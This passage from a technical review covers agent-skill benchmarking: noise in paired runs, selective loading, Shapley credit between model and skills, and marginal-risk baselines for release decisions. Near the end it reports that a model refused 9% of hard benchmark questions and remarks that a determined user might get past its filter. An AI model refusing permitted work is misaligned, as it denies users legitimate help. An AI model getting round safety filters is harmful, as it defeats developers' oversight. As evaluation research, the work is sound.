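| All | 1,531 | 206 | 727 | 598 |

An agent that failed every unaided run can't do worse with a skill, which rules out a loss in 60% of the cells. The 206 losses are 13.5% of all cells but 34% of those where a loss was possible. An agent that passed every unaided run can't improve, and a single failure in three runs with the skill counts as a loss of 33 points. Losses would therefore cluster among agents that do well unaided even if skills had no effect.

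If no skill had any effect, chance alone would produce about 368 negative cells, many more than the 206 observed. A few skills could still be harmful, because many helpful ones could offset them in the total.

### Regression to the mean

The worst losses are partly due to bad luck, so new runs of the same cells should show smaller losses. This is called *regression to the mean*. Zhang and Long measured it in the 1,448 cells that had at least two runs per arm. They set aside one run from each arm, used the rest to pick the cells where skills seemed to hurt, and then checked those cells in the runs they had set aside. They repeated this with 2,000 random splits.

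The selected cells, about 163 per split, had lost an average of 55.6 points in the runs used to pick them. In the held-out runs they lost 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 12.9, so most of the apparent harm disappeared, but probably not all of it. The remaining loss suggests that skills do hurt some agents on some tasks, although a temporary fault that affected several runs in one arm could produce a similar loss. We also can't tell from this average which cells were harmed, because 24% of the selected cells lost points in the held-out runs and 19% gained them.

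The same thing happened with agents that seemed not to need help. Cells that scored at least 80% unaided in the selection runs appeared to lose 20.8 points with skills, but on held-out runs they lost 0.1 points.

### Rules that load a skill only when it should help

To avoid loading harmful skills, Zhang and Long tried a rule that skips a skill if the agent scores at least 80% without it. In a replay of the recorded runs, the rule appeared to score 2.65 points higher than always loading the skill.

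A useless skill can produce the same kind of gain. Suppose an agent passes a task 70% of the time with or without the skill. All three unaided runs pass with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. When that happens, the rule skips the skill, and the replay credits the agent with the recorded score of 100%. In all other cases, the rule loads the skill and the agent scores 70% on average. The expected score is

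0.343 × 100% + 0.657 × 70% = 80.3%

The rule seems to add 10.3 points, but the whole gain is luck, because the replay scores the decision on the same lucky runs used to make it.

Zhang and Long also checked this rule and several others by shuffling the labels, which removes any real effect of the skill, and by scoring the decisions on held-out runs. Two of the rules in the table use a machine-learning model that predicts the skill's effect from the unaided score, the harness and features of the skill's files. The figures are gains in points over always loading the skill.

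| Rule | Same runs | Shuffled labels | Held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the skill if the unaided score is at least 80% | +2.65 | +3.5 | +0.02 |
| Learned rule that seeks the largest gain | +2.79 | +6.1 | −0.13 |
| Learned rule that avoids losses | +1.72 | +5.5 | −0.89 |
| Use whichever arm scored higher | +5.46 | +9.5 | −1.65 |

Every rule appeared to help on the runs used to guide it, and the apparent benefit was even larger when the skills could not have had any effect. No rule significantly improved results on held-out runs, and choosing the higher-scoring arm made them significantly worse.

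These rules used at most three unaided runs, so a rule with better information might still work. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) test the model without the skill on a separate task generated from the skill's contents. They retire the skill for that model if the model scores at least 80% and some other model gains from the skill on the same task. If no other model gains, the task may be too easy to need the skill.

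Wang and colleagues use the unaided score because a gain near zero may mean either that the model succeeds without the skill or that it fails even with it. More runs of the same task won't distinguish the two. On SkillsBench, a published rule that retires skills with a gain near zero removed 31 skills, and for 28 of them no run had fully passed the test task, with or without the skill. When Wang and colleagues checked decisions against a second task, that rule had retired 45% of the skills whose task the model failed both with and without the skill, compared with 14% for the unaided score. One task per skill still isn't enough, because the unaided-score rule's agreement between two tasks for the same skill was only 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gain rule scored 0.23.

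Selective loading may be more useful for reducing the amount of text loaded than for raising scores. Guo and colleagues used their 240 paired results to build a rule for when to load a skill, then tested it on 160 new questions. With the rule, the model answered 91.3% correctly and loaded a skill for 26.3% of the questions. When a language model made the loading decision without past results, it loaded skills for 98.8% of the questions and accuracy was the same. They ran each condition only once, so they could have missed a difference of a few points.

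### How small an effect the runs can detect

The absence of significant losses in SkillsBench is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the benchmark has few runs per task. If *m* pairings of model and harness each attempt a task *k* times per arm, and the pass rate is near *p*, the standard error of the task's gain is about

√(2p(1 − p) / mk)

With 18 pairings, three runs per arm and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error of the difference is 9.6 points. A test that looks only for losses, with a 5% false alarm rate, has an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of about 2.5 standard errors. Zhang and Long put that loss at roughly 24 points for three runs per arm and 13 points for ten. Correcting for testing all 83 tasks raises the three-run figure to between 28 and 39 points.

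By the same formula, detecting a loss of 7.4 points would take more than 30 runs per arm in each of the 18 pairings. With three runs per arm, a single pairing has a standard error of 41 points on one task, so it can detect almost no change smaller than going from failing every run to passing every run, or the opposite.

Even researchers who do this calculation can get it wrong. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) plans a comparison from 288 starting points in 144 tasks, with three runs per arm, and estimates that it will detect differences of 8 to 10 points. An earlier draft gave 4 to 5 points, which did not follow from its formula.

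An average over many tasks is more precise than the result for any one of them. Its squared standard error is roughly

(variance of the true gain between tasks) / N + 2 × (variance between runs of one task) / Nk

where *N* is the number of tasks. More runs shrink only the second part, while more tasks shrink both. In an invented example with one model and one harness, true gains have a standard deviation of 25 points between tasks, and repeated runs of a task have one of 30. The last column gives the gain that an ordinary two-sided test would detect 80% of the time.

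| Design | Runs per arm | Standard error (points) | Detectable gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 tasks, 3 runs each | 261 | 3.8 | 10.5 |
| 87 tasks, 10 runs each | 870 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| 174 tasks, 3 runs each | 522 | 2.7 | 7.4 |

Doubling the number of tasks helps more than raising the runs per task from three to ten, and requires fewer runs in total. All three designs could detect a gain from curated skills as large as the SkillsBench average. None could detect the 3.0-point gain that Claude showed with the registry when the curated skills were absent from the collection. Detecting that gain would take more than 1,000 tasks at three runs each under these assumptions. Establishing it for the 84 tasks in that study, without generalizing to other tasks, would take about 19 runs of each task per arm.

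### Timeouts

A run that reaches its time limit may never get a score from the marker. Zhang and Long count such runs as failures, because the agent did not finish the job. Of the 387 timeouts that did get a score, 385 scored zero. They also repeated the analysis with the unscored timeouts left out:

| Result | Counted as failures | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with a lower score with skills | 206 | 169 |
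| Unaided score in the second batch | 26.4% | 31.7% |
| Timeouts without skills, second batch | 24.1% | 7.1% |
| Timeouts with skills, second batch | 23.6% | 9.0% |

Leaving them out changed the gain by more than 5 points on 20 tasks and by more than 10 points on seven. It also made skills appear to cause timeouts, although timeout rates in the full data were almost equal in the two arms. The main conclusions about gains and losses were the same with or without them.

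Li and colleagues count a timeout as a failure only if they have no completed run to replace it with. This can inflate a score: an agent that times out on half its runs and passes the rest has a true success rate of 50%, but would score 100% if every timeout were replaced. Timeouts make up between 1% and 2% of the runs in each arm of their published results, compared with about 24% in the second batch above. The replacement rule may explain only part of that gap, because the two sets of runs also differ in other ways.

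### A specification for a three-arm study

- **Size.** Choose the smallest gain worth detecting, estimate the variation from a pilot, and calculate the number of tasks and runs before starting. Around 90 tasks with three runs per arm may be enough for an average gain of 10 points. Claims about single tasks need at least ten runs per arm from many pairings, and will still miss losses below about 13 points.
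- **Pairing.** Run all three arms on the same tasks with the same model and harness. Mix the arms in random order so that a slow server or an outage doesn't fall on only one of them.
- **Analysis.** Average the runs of each task, then use a paired bootstrap over tasks for the curated gain, the registry gain and the discovery loss. For single tasks, use label shuffling and correct for the number of tests.
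- **Held-out data.** The best of several noisy scores is usually too high, so *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) ranks models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scores them on the other half. Do the same when picking the best search engine or version of a skill. To check whether particular tasks are harmed, set aside runs of those tasks. Test any rule for loading skills on tasks that played no part in designing it, and repeat its evaluation with shuffled labels.
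- **Timeouts and faults.** Count timeouts as failures in every arm. Rerun only faults outside the agent's control, such as a network failure, and decide which faults qualify before seeing the results.
- **Reporting.** Give the three scores, their differences with confidence intervals, and the numbers of tasks and runs. Add the number of tasks that improved and got worse, how many had an unaided score of zero, the timeouts in each arm, and the share of runs that opened a skill. Publish the result of every run, so that others can repeat the tests.

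## Dividing the credit between model and skill

Even with enough runs to measure every score precisely, the scores may not show how much of an agent's success comes from its model and how much from its skills. If skills help one model more than another, the same scores are consistent with several ways of dividing the credit. For example, two of the models that Li and colleagues ran in the OpenHands harness for SkillsBench gained different amounts from skills. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rose from 16.0% to 20.1%, a gain of 4.1 points, and GPT-5.5 rose from 51.5% to 67.3%, a gain of 15.8 points.

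The lowest and highest scores are 51.3 points apart, and the skills' share of that gap depends on whether the skills or the model is changed first. Installing the skills first adds 4.1 points, and switching to GPT-5.5 then adds 47.2. Switching the model first adds 35.5 points, and the skills then add 15.8. Both calculations are correct, but skills account for 8% of the gap in the first case and 31% in the second.

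The difference between the two gains is the interaction between model and skills. With N and C again standing for the no-skill and curated scores, and *w* and *s* for the weaker and the stronger model,

interaction = (C_s − N_s) − (C_w − N_w)

Here the interaction is 15.8 − 4.1, or 11.7 points. It is positive when skills help the stronger model more, negative when they help it less, and zero when they add the same number of points to both. Those 11.7 points appear only when the stronger model is combined with skills, so further testing can't assign them to either one. Knowing the cause doesn't help either. GPT-5.5 opened the task's skills about twice as often as Flash Lite, which may explain much of the interaction, but one could still credit the extra points to the model for opening the skills or to the skills themselves.

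An interaction is also noisier than the gains it is calculated from. If each gain has a standard error of about 4 points, as in the earlier example with 87 tasks, the interaction's standard error is 5 or 6 points. This interaction is probably real, but the estimate of its size is rough.

### The Shapley value

The usual way to share out an interaction comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn something together should divide it. His answer was to let the players join one at a time, record what each adds on joining, and average over every possible order. For an agent, the players are its components and the earnings are its score. If v(S) is the score with the set of components S, the *Shapley value* of component *i* out of *n* is

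φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other components, and |S| is the number of components in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the components in S come before *i*.

Two components can be added in only two orders. Skills get the average of 4.1 and 15.8, about 10 points, and the model gets the average of 47.2 and 35.5, about 41. Each component's share equals what it adds when it comes first, plus half the interaction.

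The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the whole difference, here 51.3 points.
- *Symmetry*: two components that add the same amount to every combination get equal shares.
- *Null player*: a component that never changes the score gets nothing.
- *Linearity*: a component's share of the average of two benchmarks is the average of its shares on each.

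These conditions are reasonable, but the result is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't predict the effect of any change to the agent. Nobody who installs the skills will see the 10-point gain credited to them. For a company that already uses GPT-5.5, the relevant figure for what the skills would add is 15.8 points.

The split also depends on the comparison model. The table divides GPT-5.5's score with skills, 67.3%, using four starting points. Some sums are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

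| Starting point | Points to divide | Skills added first | Skills added last | Skills' Shapley value | Model's Shapley value | Skills' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 67.3 | 0 | 15.8 | 7.9 | 59.4 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.3 | 4.1 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 41.4 | 19% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 49.2 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 16.3 | 32.9 | 33% |
| GLM 5.1 | 34.6 | 25.7 | 15.8 | 20.8 | 13.9 | 60% |

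MiniMax M2.7 rose from 18.1% to 34.9% with skills, nearly the same gain as GPT-5.5. It therefore hardly matters whether the change of model or the addition of skills is counted first, and skills get credit for 16.3 of the 49.2 points between MiniMax M2.7 without skills and GPT-5.5 with them. When the starting model is GLM 5.1, skills get most of the credit. GPT-5.5, its skills and its score are the same in every row, so the split changes only because the starting model does.

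Starting from no model at all may look like the neutral choice. But a folder of advice scores zero without a model to read it, so the formula then gives the skills exactly half of their measured gain, whatever they contain. (A skill with a script that does the job unassisted would be an exception.)

The result also depends on how one counts the components. Suppose an agent passes a task only with a strong model and both files of a two-file skill. The skill gets half the credit if it counts as one component. If each file counts separately, the model and the two files get a third each, so the skill's total rises to two thirds.

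Even the sign of an interaction can depend on the unit. Skills raised MiniMax M2.7's score by slightly more percentage points than GPT-5.5's. But they closed 32.6% of GPT-5.5's gap to a perfect score and only 20.5% of MiniMax's. The gain in odds (the ratio of passes to failures) was again larger for MiniMax, whose odds rose by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.9 for GPT-5.5. Two studies that use different units can therefore report interactions of opposite sign and both be correct.

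### Credit for the parts of a harness

Researchers often add components in one fixed order and credit each with the rise it produces. In *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (Jung and Son, 2026), the agent plays a version of Battleship in which it can ask questions but gets unreliable answers. A program that tracks where the ships might be and fires at the likeliest square won 50.0% of 54 games. Adding a planning layer, still without a language model, raised this to 74.1%. The last version added a language model, which was used on 4.3% of turns. It won 53.7% of games, compared with 55.6% for the version immediately before it.

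Jung and Son conclude that planning contributes most of the performance and the model contributes little. The model would look far more important if the layers had been added in a different order. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini won 77.8% of the games without any of these layers, so if it had come first, planning would have had little left to add. The model in the last layer was also much smaller than gpt-5-mini, and it joined a program that could already play. The versions also differ in more than the layer each one adds. In the third version, the win rate had already dropped to 57.4% with the new feature, a way of revising plans, switched off.

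Testing every combination avoids having to choose an order. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, did this for five components of an agent running Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now old model. Each component was a block of text in the prompt, so there were 2⁵ = 32 combinations, each tested on 100 questions. HotpotQA asks questions that need facts from several articles and scores answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the right one. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The Shapley values were:

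| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Apart from rounding, the HotpotQA values add up to the rise in score from 0.047 with no components to 0.210 with all five, as the efficiency property requires. A negative value means that the component lowered the score on average.

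Tool use appears to contribute most of the score, but the block of text on tool use also contained the command for submitting an answer. Liu acknowledges that agents without this block scored so badly partly because they lacked the proper way to submit their work. The Shapley value treats each component as a unit, so it can't separate the effect of a tool's action from that of the information it returns, or either of these from the effect of a submission rule.

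The averages can also hide large differences. Reflection has an average value of +0.004 on HotpotQA, but over ten repeated runs, adding it to tool use alone lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.193. Adding it to tool use and structured reasoning made almost no difference (0.215 and 0.220). With a Llama model of 70 billion parameters, adding it to tool use raised the score by 0.072. A developer can't tell from the average whether to include reflection.

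Liu calls these values exact because the calculation covers all 32 combinations, but it uses scores from only a single run of each. One combination of four components scored 0.254 in that run and averaged 0.170 over ten runs. Liu also reports that some components hurt in a small combination and help in a larger one. The clearest example depends on the 0.254 score, so it may be partly due to luck.

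Credit also depends on which outcome one counts. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested customer-service agents with two aids: a plan written in advance for each task, and a checker that reviews the finished job. The plans raised success by 7.2 points compared with shuffled policy text of the same length. The checker could not raise success because it acted after the agent had finished. But it rejected 61% of wrong results, along with 17% of right ones, and cut the rate at which the system accepted a wrong result from 57% to 21%. The checker therefore gets no credit if v is the success rate, but most of the credit if v is the rate of avoiding false successes.

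### Shares of the variance

A different kind of split starts from many agents and asks how much of the spread in their scores goes with each component. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open-weight models in each of five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. They write each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

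A model's effect is its average score across all harnesses minus the overall average, and a harness's effect is its average score across all models minus the overall average. The interaction for a model-harness pair is the pair's average score minus the sum of the overall average and the two effects. Squaring each term and summing over all the runs gives its part of the total variation. The parts add up exactly because every model ran in every harness equally often.

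Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, differences between repeated runs for 18%, and the harness and its interaction with the model for 12% each. On questions about long patient records, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%. Much of the harness's effect was on whether the agent delivered an answer at all. For a given model, the share of runs with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points, while scores on the questions that every harness answered usually differed by 2 to 6.

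Changing the harness affected some models much more than others. On browser tasks, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 26% of the time in Claude Code and never in Codex, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded 47% of the time in Claude Code and 42% in Codex.

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) estimated similar shares from public leaderboards using *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Each submitted agent is a test-taker, and the log of its odds of solving a task equals its ability minus the task's difficulty. Its ability is the sum of a model part, a harness part (Bulut's "scaffold") and a part specific to that pairing of model and harness. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs and feature requests from Python projects. The table gives each part's percentage of the variance in ability.

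| Data | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 agents | 53 | 38 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 well-connected agents | 81 | 14 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 agents | 88 | 8 | 4 |

The estimates in the first row are not very reliable, because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness. When a model and a harness appear only with each other, the data can't separate their effects, so the split depends on the statistical model's assumptions. The second row includes only models that ran in at least two harnesses, and harnesses that ran at least two of those models. That left only ten models and ten harnesses, so the estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 54% to 93% for the model and 2% to 39% for the harness. Terminal-Bench has more overlap between models and harnesses, and it gives similar results with narrower intervals.

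The share credited to the pairing of model and harness is small, but the pairing matters for particular agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in a harness from the software company EPAM. GPT-4o got one of its worst there, 26%, but reached 38 to 39% in two other harnesses. The pair term also includes chance and unrecorded differences between versions, so it doesn't measure only the interaction between model and harness. Bulut warns that none of these effects is causal, because the teams chose which model to put in which harness.

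### Why a share of variance isn't a share of success

The 81% is the share of the variance between the particular coding agents tested that is attributed to the model, not the share of an agent's work that the model does. If all the agents had used the same harness, the harness's share of the variance would have been zero, even though none of them could have opened a file without it.

The SkillsBench scores show how much the choice of agents matters. Li and colleagues tested 15 models in OpenHands, each with and without skills. Applying the *MedicalHarness* formulas to those 30 scores, with skills in place of the harness, gives these percentages:

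| Models included | Model | Skills | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 56 | 38 | 6 |
| 12, leaving out GPT-5.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 24 | 67 | 9 |

Leaving out the strongest model and the two weakest reverses the ranking. The other 12 models' scores and their gains from skills are unchanged, but these models are more alike, so differences between models account for less of the spread in scores. A similar reversal occurred with the questions about patient records, where scores varied more with the model than with the harness among all five models, but more with the harness among the three in the main comparison.

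Differences in the range of models compared help to explain why some claims seem to conflict. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that, on long tasks and with models of comparable strength, changing the harness often moves scores as much as changing the model, or more. Bulut's SWE-bench agents date from October 2023 to September 2026, and three years of progress in models makes the model's share large. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, has an example with similar models. Moving the model HY4 from one harness to another raised its score by 11.0 points, while the gain from switching to HY4 in a fixed harness was only 5.1 points over a smaller model and 6.0 over a rival.

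A variance share can still help decide what to hold fixed in a comparison, or which choice is likely to matter more among the available options. Estimating shares for models, harnesses and skills together requires running every combination, as Dong and colleagues plan to do.

### Valuing whole skills

If the model and harness stay fixed and there is only one skill, its Shapley value is the curated gain. Dividing credit becomes a problem when an agent has several skills, because they can duplicate or depend on one another.

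The *leave-one-out* method values each part by how much the score drops when only that part is removed. If two skills teach the same technique and either one adds 20 points, removing one changes nothing, so leave-one-out values both at zero. The Shapley value gives each 10 points. If a job needs three skills and fails when any one is missing, leave-one-out credits each skill with the entire gain, so the credits add up to three times the actual gain. The Shapley value gives each skill a third of the gain.

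Dividing the credit equally among duplicates makes each skill's value depend on what else is installed. If three more people publish copies of the first skill, five interchangeable skills share 20 points and each gets 4, even though the original is as useful as before. In a registry with many near-duplicates, a low Shapley value could mean either that a skill is useless or that it is popular and many people have copied it.

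No published study seems to have calculated Shapley values for whole skills in a large library. The closest work, *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025), estimates them for tools. It gave an agent up to eight tools, such as a calculator and a stock-price lookup, and ran it with different subsets. Eight tools have 256 subsets, and the method samples about half of them. In a test that added four irrelevant tools, the tool needed for a question scored 0.53 on average and the irrelevant ones 0.07.

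However, v in that experiment is the similarity between the agent's answer and the answer it gives with all its tools. A tool that reliably made the answer wrong would get a high value, because removing it would change the answer a lot. The method finds the tools that influence an agent, but v would have to be the pass rate to find the ones that help.

### Valuing the steps inside a skill

The same formula can divide credit among the steps of a skill, with each step as a player. In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split three SkillsBench skills into 9, 10 and 11 blocks of instructions and tested every combination of blocks. They ran each of the 3,584 resulting versions on three test cases, for a total of 10,752 runs.

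One of the most valuable blocks, worth 11.6 points, was an instruction in the factory-scheduling skill to keep a job on its original machine unless that would delay the start too long, in which case the agent should look for another machine. In a skill for writing offer letters, a sentence attributing a problem in Word files to spell-check, formatting changes or Word's internal structure scored −1.9 points, which may be no different from zero. The high-value blocks in these skills tended to connect a situation to an action, while the low-value ones often gave correct background that didn't lead to a decision.

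To check the values, Liu, Zhang and colleagues removed the top-ranked blocks and found that success fell faster than with other rankings. This is weaker support than an independent test would give, because they had already used the versions without those blocks, among others, to calculate the values. They also left the scripts and reference files in place throughout, so the values cover only the written instructions in SKILL.md.

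Testing longer skills requires shortcuts to limit the number of runs. In *What Is a Skill Worth?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the SkillsBench team) studied skills with 16 to 49 parts. Testing ten orders of a 50-part skill on 40 tasks would take 40,800 runs, so they tested each order on only eight tasks and stopped early once the score matched that of the full skill. Their method, SkillSV, also skips combinations that make no sense, such as one that includes an instruction to run a script but not the script itself.

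SkillSV removes each part in two ways, by deleting the text and by replacing it with neutral filler of the same length, much like a placebo skill. The result with filler measures how much the content helps. The difference between the two results measures how much the part hurts performance by taking up space in the prompt. A part should be shortened if its content is useful but its length does a lot of harm, and it can be removed if its content is useless.

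The method also separately measures the effect of the skill's name and description by testing the agent with those alone. On four benchmarks, the names and descriptions changed GPT-5.5's score by between −1.6 and +2.3 points, while the full skills added 8.3 to 51.2 points. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the instructions and files.

The values for the remaining parts added up to between 95% and 104% of the gain from the content. This is mostly a check on the arithmetic, because the steps along any order must add up to the difference between its start and end. The leave-one-out values, by contrast, added up to a loss of 50 points on a spreadsheet benchmark where the content had produced a gain of 50. Their error margins were so wide that some of this mismatch must be noise. Two redundant instructions in the spreadsheet skill showed the problem with leave-one-out more clearly. Removing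 either one barely affected the score, but removing both clearly lowered it.

The best evidence that such values are useful comes from using them to edit skills. Li, Liu and colleagues gave an editor the SkillSV values, had it shorten each skill, and tested the results on tasks not used to compute the values. The shortened skills kept 69% of the original tokens on average, and scores fell by an average of 1.3 points. None of the four score changes was statistically significant. However, the interval for the mathematics benchmark ran from a loss of 14.5 points to a gain of 4.8, so a large loss is still possible there.

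## What the split means for judging a model before release

A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't need to divide up the credit for what the agent does. If an agent can complete a dangerous task, the danger is the same whether the credit under a Shapley calculation goes to the model or to the author of a skill. The separate scores are more useful because each can be used to answer a different question.

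| Question | Score to use | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do without outside know-how? | Unaided | Users can install skills |
| What can it do with good help? | Curated | Someone may publish a better skill after the test |
| What will ordinary users get from it? | Registry | The result depends on the search engine and on the skills available that week |

The version of the model tested also has to match the question. Companies often release a model with safeguards, such as filters that block requests for dangerous help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the tests of a new model, covers two versions with identical weights, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, to measure the underlying capability, and Fable 5.1 to measure what the public will get.

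An earlier version, Fable 5, refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the model ranked at or near the top of several benchmarks when an older model answered the prompts it refused, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures. Counting refusals as failures makes sense for a score that describes ordinary use, but less sense for a capability score, because the model might be able to answer the question and a determined user might get past the filter.

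### Why the gain isn't enough

Wang and colleagues point out that a curated gain of zero can mean that the agent does well both with and without the skill, or that it does badly even with the skill. They call the skill *internalized* in the first case and *uncovered* in the second. Both cases occur in practice. In an early version of SWE-Skills-Bench, 39 of 49 skills made no difference to the pass rate. For 24 of those, the agent passed every task with and without the skill. For the other 15, it failed some tasks, and failed just as many with the skill as without.

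The table shows the results for 844 skills with one model, Qwen3.6-27B. Scores run from 0 to 1, and Wang and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high and less than 0.4 as low. The last column explains what each result would mean if the task were dangerous.

| Without the skill | With the skill | Skills | Meaning for a dangerous task |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 271 | The model can do it alone, so taking down the skill wouldn't help |
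| Low | High | 198 | The danger depends on who can get the skill |
| Low | Low | 73 | The model can't do it yet, but a better skill might change that |
| High | Low | 7 | The skill gets in the way |
| Any other combination | | 295 | At least one score is too close to the middle to call |

The model had a perfect score in both arms for 82 of these skills and scored zero in both for the other 18, so the gain is zero for all 100. Wang and colleagues prove that no measure can separate the two groups if it is always zero when the two arms are equal. The Shapley value of a single skill is one such measure.

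A gain of zero can result more often from failure in both arms than from success in both. Wang and colleagues also ran SkillsBench with skills that software had retrieved from a public collection, using two Qwen models in two harnesses. The agent passed in both arms in 6% of the paired results, passed only with the skill in 13%, passed only without it in 4%, and failed in both arms in 77%. The gain was therefore zero in 83% of pairs, and in nearly all of those the agent had failed in both arms.

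A model with a pass rate of zero can also be close to passing. For the 28 SkillsBench skills whose test tasks no run fully passed, the model without the skill met an average of 55.5% of the requirements that tested the skill's content. An assessor who saw only the pass rates of zero with and without the skill might conclude that the model was far from able to do the task.

When Wang and colleagues deleted the SkillsBench skills that their unaided-score rule marked as unnecessary and reran the affected tasks, the average score didn't measurably change, while deleting every skill lowered it by 19.1 points. This is reassuring but doesn't show that their rule is the best one, because deleting the skills marked by rival rules didn't measurably lower the score either.

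A high unaided score needs a separate check for whether the task was easy. Nearly half of the tasks on which Qwen3.6-27B scored at least 0.8 may have been easy, because no other model gained from the skill on them. This matters if the task is meant to represent a wider ability, but not if the task is itself the dangerous act.

Results for one model don't carry over well to another. When Wang and colleagues applied the same rule to four models, 37% of the skills got contradictory verdicts, while chance variation between runs flipped only 5 to 9% of one model's verdicts. The models' overall strength explained almost none of the variation in unaided scores, so an assessor can't safely infer from a general ranking which skills a new model can do without.

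### Whether a public skill should count against the model

Suppose a new model fails a dangerous task on its own but completes it with a public skill. One could argue that the developer shouldn't be held responsible for the know-how, since anyone can already read it. One could also argue that reading a procedure is different from carrying it out, and that releasing the model gives the public an agent that can do it.

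The disagreement is partly about facts. If the know-how was the only obstacle, people and older models should do about as well as the new model once they have the same skill. If carrying it out is the hard part, they should do much worse. Here is an invented example, with success rates in percent:

| | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 5 | 15 |
| Best model already available | 10 | 20 |
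| New model | 12 | 60 |

The skill is public both before and after the release, so the relevant comparison is in the right-hand column. The best existing option succeeds 20% of the time and the new model 60%, so the release adds 40 percentage points. The unaided scores differ by only 2 points. The other 38 come from the interaction between model and skill, since the skill raises the new model's score by 48 points and the old one's by 10.

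This comparison doesn't count the skill's contribution as part of what the release adds, because the people and the older model get the skill too. If the skill's script does the whole job, people and older models will also score close to 60%, and the comparison will show that the release adds little. If the developer publishes the skill together with the model, the skill wasn't available before the release, so the release adds 50 points (60 minus 10).

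Giving two models the same skills can widen or narrow the gap between them. In the SkillsBench runs in OpenHands, skills widened GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite but narrowed its lead over GLM 5.1 from 18.8 points to 8.9. An assessor who used scores without skills would underestimate what GPT-5.5 adds if only Flash Lite is already available, and overestimate it if GLM 5.1 is.

The comparison with people is harder to run. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), studies of how much a model helps people with weapons or hacking tasks typically compare it with what an internet search can provide. A public skill is on the internet, but people given only internet search may never find it. To test whether they could use it, the experimenter has to give both groups the skill but only one group the model. The experimenter should also record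 time and cost, because an agent that succeeds no more often than a specialist could still be dangerous if it works in minutes and anyone can run a thousand copies.

Releasing a strong model may also improve older ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini improved when it built its own harness, but it did much better with harnesses built by stronger models. A new model could presumably write skills for weaker ones too. These harnesses and skills would exist only because of the release, so a comparison limited to skills that were public beforehand would leave them out.

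### Choosing the baseline

Risk researchers call the risk that a release adds its *marginal risk*. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) offers a widely cited framework for measuring it in models whose weights anyone can download. As *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises it, an assessor specifies the threat, examines existing risk and defences, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states assumptions and uncertainties. For an agent with skills, the existing risk should include what people and available models can do with the public skills.

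*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the same idea to whole scenarios. It uses historical frequencies, past cases and expert review to estimate how likely each step is when no language model is involved, then estimates how much language models change that probability. This covers parts of an attack that a benchmark leaves out, but the result depends heavily on expert judgment.

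The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of baseline: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. As of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models in them. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that if a rival had already released an equally capable model with weaker protections, keeping their own strict might barely reduce the total risk.

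Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can reliably assess a rival's model and protections. They also point out that some harms grow with the number of users, so a second risky model can add risk even if it is no more capable than the first. They compare this to aviation, where a company would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

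A baseline that moves with each release can also hide a large increase. If ten successive models each add 5 points to the success rate on a dangerous task, every developer can report a small change from the previous model while the total rises by 50 points. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this effect and finds that developers are inconsistent about whether their baseline includes existing AI. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still list the lack of a shared baseline as an unsolved problem.

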